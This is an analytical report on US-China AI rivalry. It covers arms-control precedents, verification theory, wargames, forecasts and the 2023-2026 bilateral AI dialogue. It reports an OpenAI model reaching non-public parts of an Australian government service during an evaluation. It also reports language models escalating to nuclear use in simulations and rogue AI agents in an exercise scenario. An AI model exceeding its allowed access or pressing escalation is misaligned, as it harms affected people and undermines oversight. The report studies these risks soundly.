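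The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other with nuclear weapons for about 42 years, from 1949 to 1991, without a nuclear war. It's unclear from that record how much luck was involved, because a long peace is possible even when the risk of war is worryingly high.

| Assumed chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of getting through 42 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
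| 5% | 12% |

Secure retaliation probably did more than the treaties to prevent nuclear war, because it came first. But even a 1% annual risk of nuclear war would be too high if governments could reduce it with little sacrifice. The nuclear case also supports only balances in which both sides can safely wait. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, a government would have to sabotage its rival's AI before the rival succeeded.

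### Warships, germs and hackers

After the First World War, the naval powers were entering an expensive race to build battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, allowing Britain and the United States equal amounts and Japan three-fifths as much. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships.

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), these naval treaties had no inspectors and did not need them. A battleship took years to build in an open dock, where spies and journalists could see it. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though competition in aircraft and land forces continued. But good information about Japan's shipyards did not help the other powers when Japan openly withdrew. Its government would no longer accept an inferior position and gave notice in 1934, and the main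 limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed for a different reason, its lack of inspections. Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, so American restraint came before the rule. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons worldwide, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Moscow blamed on tainted meat until 1992.

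The Biological Weapons Convention gave countries a standard by which to condemn germ weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from making them. Soviet cheating did less damage to the balance of power than it might have, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have no such protection if cheating could produce a decisive strategic advantage.

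The closest precedent for an agreement between Washington and Beijing concerns hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The deal was a political promise with no inspectors, and it did not cover ordinary spying.

The promise seemed to work at first, but break-ins by groups based in China had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that they had fallen by about 90% in two years. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption in them. Washington was also threatening sanctions just before the summit. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and prosecutors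 had charged two hackers they linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

The agreement probably reinforced a change that was already under way, and perhaps kept commercial hacking down for a year or two. Its effect is hard to measure more precisely because hackers may have become better at hiding. Beijing denied the accusations, and the two governments had no agreed way to settle who was right.

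### Why proof can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why governments so rarely limit arms when they could all save money by doing so. A country can let inspectors in to prove that it isn't cheating, but the inspectors may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to prevent it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the first state will keep an agreement only if

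[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save under the agreement, G is what the new weapons would gain for a state that cheats, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

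Suppose, using invented figures, that S is 1, G is 10 and k is 0.1. If a secret effort has a 5% chance of success in each period, monitors must have at least a 37% chance of catching it. If the chance of success is 10%, they need at least an 89% chance. Suppose also that any inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of violations would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. The two states can then reach a deal if the chance of success is 5%, but not if it is 10%.

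In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. They think the cost of the monitoring itself, which is the obstacle in Gan's model, is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race.

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people on earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which helped lead to the invasion of 2003.

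Between the world wars, Britain's Admiralty had a similar fear that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had become. The British government resisted the checks that France wanted for limits on armies and air forces.

The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of those rivalries, not how much arming resulted from the problem their theory describes. The theory is better at explaining which weapons governments agree to limit than how long an agreement lasts. For example, Japan's departure from the naval treaties had little to do with inspections.

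### Checking missiles at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how two hostile governments can prove their compliance while still keeping secrets. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections were essential because many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own sites.

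The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the problem harder. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

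The negotiators used that difference of 20 centimetres. Up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk and watch the gates day and night, but could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured railcars big enough to hold a banned missile, and an X-ray system called CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the second stage. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and look inside. Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a rocket motor plant in Utah.

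Despite this careful arrangement, Soviet officials objected in early 1990 to how CargoScan worked, and the two sides had to agree on technical changes before it began operating that March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the inspectors got the information they needed without seeing how the permitted missile worked.

The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had ended in 2001, and monitoring the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant would not have revealed a missile made elsewhere. American officials had first told Congress of their concerns in 2011. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to tolerate violations to keep the arms control process alive. The eight-year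 delay fits that criticism, though governments also need time to establish what a secret weapon can do.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works commonly justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could cause global harm. They also acknowledge large differences. AI is a general technology used throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, it is changing fast, and software is harder to monitor than uranium.

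Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that won't work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is reasonable but modest, since making a proposal easier to discuss doesn't necessarily make it more likely to succeed. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging much with a nuclear case or theory, so the review is a better guide to how researchers use the comparison than to how many accept it.

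A more demanding test, based on Coe and Vaynman's argument, is whether a rival can see what an agreement limits and tell it apart from civilian equipment.

| What an agreement limits | Visible without inspectors? | Easy to tell from civilian equipment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | Yes | Limits lasted more than a decade |
| Missiles in silos | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Limits in 1972 |
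| Mobile missiles | Only partly | Yes | A ban with inspections in 1987 |
| Germ weapons | Barely | No | A ban that the Soviet Union broke |
| Large AI data centres | Mostly | No | No US-China limits |
| Trained AI models | No | No | No US-China limits |

Trained models look more like germ weapons than missiles on this test. They are easy to copy, and the same model may write advertisements and plan cyberattacks. Inspectors who examined a model closely enough to know what it could do might also learn how to build one. Private ownership makes this worse, since a company would expose its secrets to commercial rivals as well as to a foreign government.

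Data centres are easier to monitor because they are large and need chips that few factories can make. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepare in advance and concentrate on hardware. But hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Once a trained model has leaked, it is also too late to control it by counting the chips that trained it. And satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is training a frontier model or serving customers.

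The US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978 are a discouraging precedent. Moscow wanted any ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which could approach and handle satellites. Washington considered the shuttle a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove that it would never be used as a weapon. The two governments never agreed on a ban, although they did limit missiles. AI has many more civilian uses than the shuttle did, so a similar assurance would probably be even harder to give.

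Timing is another difference. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline 18 years after Hiroshima and agreed the first limits on missile numbers 27 years after it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the wider system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades to build and still has serious gaps. After Hiroshima, every government also knew what the bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. If AI develops as fast as many frontier lab leaders expect, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on limits much sooner, and perhaps without a crisis like the one over Cuba to persuade them.

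## Simulated crises, forecasts and opinion surveys

When people simulate the AI rivalry between the United States and China, they usually race, and the few agreements they reach tend to break down. The evidence for this comes mainly from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

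### Intelligence Rising

Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the other teams are choosing. A team can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

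The teams work towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report frequencies in words and give few counts:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| Teams deceived one another | In most games |
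| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader deploying its AI | In quite a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly | In a few games |
| At least one party broke such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last row is striking because facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team a delay in almost every game, and many players were already worried about AI safety.

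The game often ended in a balance between rivals rather than a single winner, because several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. But the balance wasn't safe, since each team then had to roll for its AI's safety, and one failure would spoil the outcome for everyone. If two AIs each had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both were safe would be only 64%.

Some of these results come from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it isn't surprising that governments reacted too slowly. Players also know when the game is about to end and, unlike real governments, won't have to live with the consequences, so they have little reason to protect a reputation for honesty on the last turn. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and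 they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included someone who worked, or was training to work, in AI development or governance. Of the games played in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, but this mostly reflects how Western players imagine Beijing would act.

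The games are better evidence of how a misunderstanding could start a war. A runner-up that doesn't know what the leader will do with its AI may see deployment as a threat to its survival and attack first. After watching this happen, the facilitators became much more worried about war. They now think the two sides need to agree that whoever gets the AI first will leave the other's system of government alone. They admit it would be hard to hold the winner to this.

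TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator supplied that link, the game can't confirm it. The game does show players how a measure meant to slow a rival's AI could escalate a much older dispute.

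### Crisis exercises in Washington and Europe

RAND has run shorter exercises in which the players act as senior American officials advising the president. Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours and is meant to prepare for a crisis rather than predict one.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

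Players' recommendations depended heavily on their existing beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also had to decide whether the claims from Beijing and the company were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

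This is a believable account of how Washington might decide to race because of a claim it couldn't verify. But it can't show how Beijing would respond, because only American officials took part. CNAS (2026) has since recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese development of AGI. Such an exercise would be much more useful with a well-informed Chinese team, since the main question is what China would do next.

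Other exercises suggest that a crisis is a bad time to start cooperating. In Robot Insurgency, another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Players found they had to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that countries needed to cooperate but negotiated too slowly, and that governments depended on what the AI's developer chose to tell them. Agreed procedures for sharing information would help in both cases and need not limit AI development.

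Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's game ended very differently depending on the starting assumptions. In one, a competent and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, while the American government and companies behaved roughly as players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily. Two sessions prove little, but they suggest that China has less power than the United States to bring about a pause.

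### Language models as advisers and leaders

In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), which draws on a CNN report.

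Boarding a ship would have been dangerous, but war was far from certain. No AI was involved in 1993, when American officials wrongly believed that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the dispute angered China but led to no fighting. The worry about language models is that they can produce many more false reports like this, all confidently written.

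Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

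| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared only 14 times, counting its game against itself as two appearances, so a single appearance changes a figure by about seven percentage points. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions.

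GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, a government that expects its rival to achieve superintelligence by a certain date also faces a deadline, and a model might similarly advise it to escalate.

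None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when they were losing. Human leaders do make concessions, as in 1962, when Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba and Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne also cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. These results matter for governments that take advice from AI, but they are a poor guide to what presidents and generals would do on their own.

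Earlier models had similar tendencies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, which chose from 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and none calmed the crisis down over the course of a simulation.

But the models' behaviour may depend on the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so it isn't clear which difference from Payne's game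 mattered. If goals are the cause, an official who asks a model how to win a dispute may get much more dangerous advice than one who asks how to handle it.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 short dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deployment. Across all the dilemmas, the models failed 39% of the time to choose the action that was best for both sides together.

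That isn't quite an error rate, because a model that recommends racing in a prisoner's dilemma may be giving its own side correct advice. The results are more worrying for trust dilemmas, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 31% of these and China's DeepSeek V3.2 in 26%. If Washington followed one and Beijing the other, and the models' answers were independent, both sides would cooperate only about 8% of the time. Restraint without binding rules depends on this kind of trust, which advice from these models could undermine.

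Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote and screened the dilemmas, and newer models may answer differently. Cobben and colleagues also improved outcomes by up to 31% by changing the situation, and adding a mediator worked best.

### Forecasts of how much time is left

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

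Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of this acceleration, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, which, with the same 80% share, would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 to 2.4 times. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant overall acceleration.

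Such forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, but less than three months later the three forecasters revised their forecasts sharply. Earlier, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster had doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, and called these guesses unstable.

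If the November forecast is right, Washington and Beijing have about a year to agree on any limits before AI can take over AI research. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so it doesn't estimate the chance of an agreement. It also doesn't settle how the gap between the two countries will change. If China remains roughly four to eight months behind, a Chinese equivalent would follow in late 2027 or in 2028, but automated research might itself widen the gap.

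Forecasts can also affect the contest they describe. Chinese officials who believed this one might push harder for talks or prepare to sabotage American data centres, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

### What researchers and the public think

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI, even though this outcome is part of the first and so can't be more likely.

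People who knew the field well answered both questions, yet the difference in wording doubled the answer, enough to change the result of a simple race model. The researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

Americans have tended to prefer AI rules to faster development. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules won by 80% to 9%. But the question did not mention China, and some people who want rules might change their minds if they thought a rival would ignore the rules.

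In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population. Ipsos asked about products, not about whether Chinese people want their government to race, and people who like using a chatbot may still want strict limits on superintelligence.

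Neither government has to follow public opinion. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, and American voters choose a president on many issues besides AI. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, even though most Americans in Gallup's survey had preferred domestic AI rules.

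## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Since 2023 the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit AI development, and they have not announced any way to check that these promises are kept. These few agreements are the only direct evidence of what each government will accept from the other.

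### The Biden years

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on the risks of AI. They also restored high-level contacts between their armed forces, which Beijing had suspended in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The suspension is a bad sign for any channel meant for emergencies, because it came when tension was high.

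The AI talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Afterwards, American officials said they had complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had complained about American restrictions.

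The mismatch may have reflected different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the AI dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk, run by its national security staff. If so, better-matched experts would help only a little, because the two governments would still want different things from the meeting.

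Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It covers the decision to launch but not the use of AI to detect an attack or choose targets. Neither country can check what happens inside the other's command centres. Neither gave up much by agreeing, because neither had shown any wish to let AI make the decision to launch.

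Two months earlier, about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a plan in Seoul for the responsible military use of AI, which included a similar statement on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse the plan. Beijing may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington.

### China's plan for global rules

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its strategy for winning the AI race, China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. In the plan, China gave the United Nations the central role and called for help for poorer countries, common technical standards, safety testing and shared information about threats. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

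None of this would cap the power of AI models. Beijing supports global governance mostly because it wants institutions in which developing countries have a voice and no country can easily shut China out of the technology. That support does not imply support for limits on frontier AI.

China has had some success in recruiting partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its annual AI conference in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI at the September summit because it feared that these partnerships were giving Beijing the upper hand.

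American officials oppose global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

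### Why the talks resumed

The Trump administration at first let the dialogue lapse. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged the incoming team to continue it recalls that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire". That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel.

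The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thought Trump was right to put AI on the agenda. The AI models Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. A model built in either country could help someone cause catastrophic harm anywhere. This is a good reason to talk even for a country that expects to win the race, because a lead of several months does not protect American banks from a model that criminals can download.

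The two presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. By July, officials were planning a first meeting for September, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion left out chip export controls. This seems to be a change from Geneva, since Beijing later accepted a channel without any public US concession on chips.

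China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using this channel should help the AI talks, because trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention. But if the tariff negotiations collapse, the AI talks could collapse too.

### One agreement, two texts

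Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results: the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing in a text of eight points that both its State Council and its foreign ministry released. The passages on AI are nearly the same, but not quite:

| | White House | Chinese government |
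|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on establishing them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |

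Trump proposed calling AI in general "super intelligence". Beijing kept writing "AI", so either Xi agreed to the new term only out of politeness or the White House overstated his agreement. Although the name itself matters little, the discrepancy is a reason for caution about other agreements that only one side has described.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. In an emergency, this could be more useful than the AI channel. If an autonomous drone opened fire in the Taiwan Strait, commanders would need to talk to each other within minutes rather than go through Treasury officials.

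Neither text limits what either country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, wrote as the summit ended that it had produced no formal AI agreement. They were more interested in the planned incident line, and their main advice is in the title of their article, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

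### A channel with no agreed threshold

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and it has drawn comparisons to the Cold War hotline. It is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose.

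Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

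An incident in June 2026 shows the difficulty. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Had the model entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Washington could have warned Beijing only if OpenAI had noticed and promptly told the US government. American officials would then have had to decide whether to admit that a company had lost control of a model, and perhaps reveal how good the model was at hacking.

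Beijing would also have to believe them. A government that had attacked could use the channel to call the attack an accident, so a warning is more credible if it comes with technical details that the other side can check. Governments like to keep such details secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he expected distrust to get in the way.

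The AI channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Regular contact between the officials who run the AI channel could make such refusals less likely, but a leader could still order them to stay silent as a protest.

Such a channel could still be very valuable to a balance without agreed limits, because a quick explanation could stop a government from sabotaging its rival's AI over a false alarm. It would not help if one country really was about to pull decisively ahead.

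### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech. China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject.

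By 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit opened in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a date for the exchange. It remains unclear whether a separate session took place before the end of the month. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. Phoenix Television's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" in consultations with China at Shenzhen* (2026), a Chinese-language report, said the American side hoped to discuss the alert channel and testing standards at the summit.

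If the two governments can't say publicly when their experts met or what they discussed, outsiders have little reason to assume that the dialogue works. A missed or merged meeting, though, would not mean that it had failed.

### Shenzhen and the military promise

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump told the assembled leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The new American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

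The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He put this in more than one way, as AsiaOne reported:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

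These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets. The order would satisfy the last version, but the drones' choice of targets would probably violate the first. Most people who worry about autonomous weapons worry about this case.

It is unclear whether Beijing accepts any of the three. Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen were about human control of AI in general, which fits Bessent's account but is not a promise about military operations. The 2024 nuclear statement was better evidence of agreement because each government published it. Bessent also described no way to check the new promise, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since a drone controlled by a soldier looks much like an autonomous one from the outside.

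The promise would go beyond the nuclear statement if both governments meant it, because it would cover conventional war. But it might be easy to keep. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each strike. A promise that fits what both sides already do doesn't restrain them much, though it could make changing that practice later more embarrassing.

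### What each government wants

Bessent reasons that the two countries can compete and still face common dangers. In the November speech, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but also that nobody should have illusions about their differences. After Shenzhen, he argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, talks make the race safer but are no reason to slow it down.

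Trump has been less consistent. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, in Shenzhen, he opposed robust regulation. Throughout, he has judged any rule by its effect on the race. He might accept a rule that bound both countries equally, but he has shown no interest in one.

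At the White House on 24 September, Xi presented cooperation as the natural course for two AI powers. He said that they should "each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other" and should together prevent people from misusing AI, according to *White House: Chinese and US leaders agree to call the technology "super intelligence"* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The phrase about guarding against each other is presumably aimed at chip controls. Washington is suspicious of Xi's request for human control of AI because he was also asking for fewer American restrictions.

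A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 28 September whether it was giving up its broader approach, since the new mechanism looked much more like the American idea of limited safety alerts. According to Sputnik's *China's Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism* (2026), spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel for global AI governance and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. So Beijing treats the bilateral dialogue as an addition to global rules, whereas Kratsios wants to prevent it from ever leading to them.

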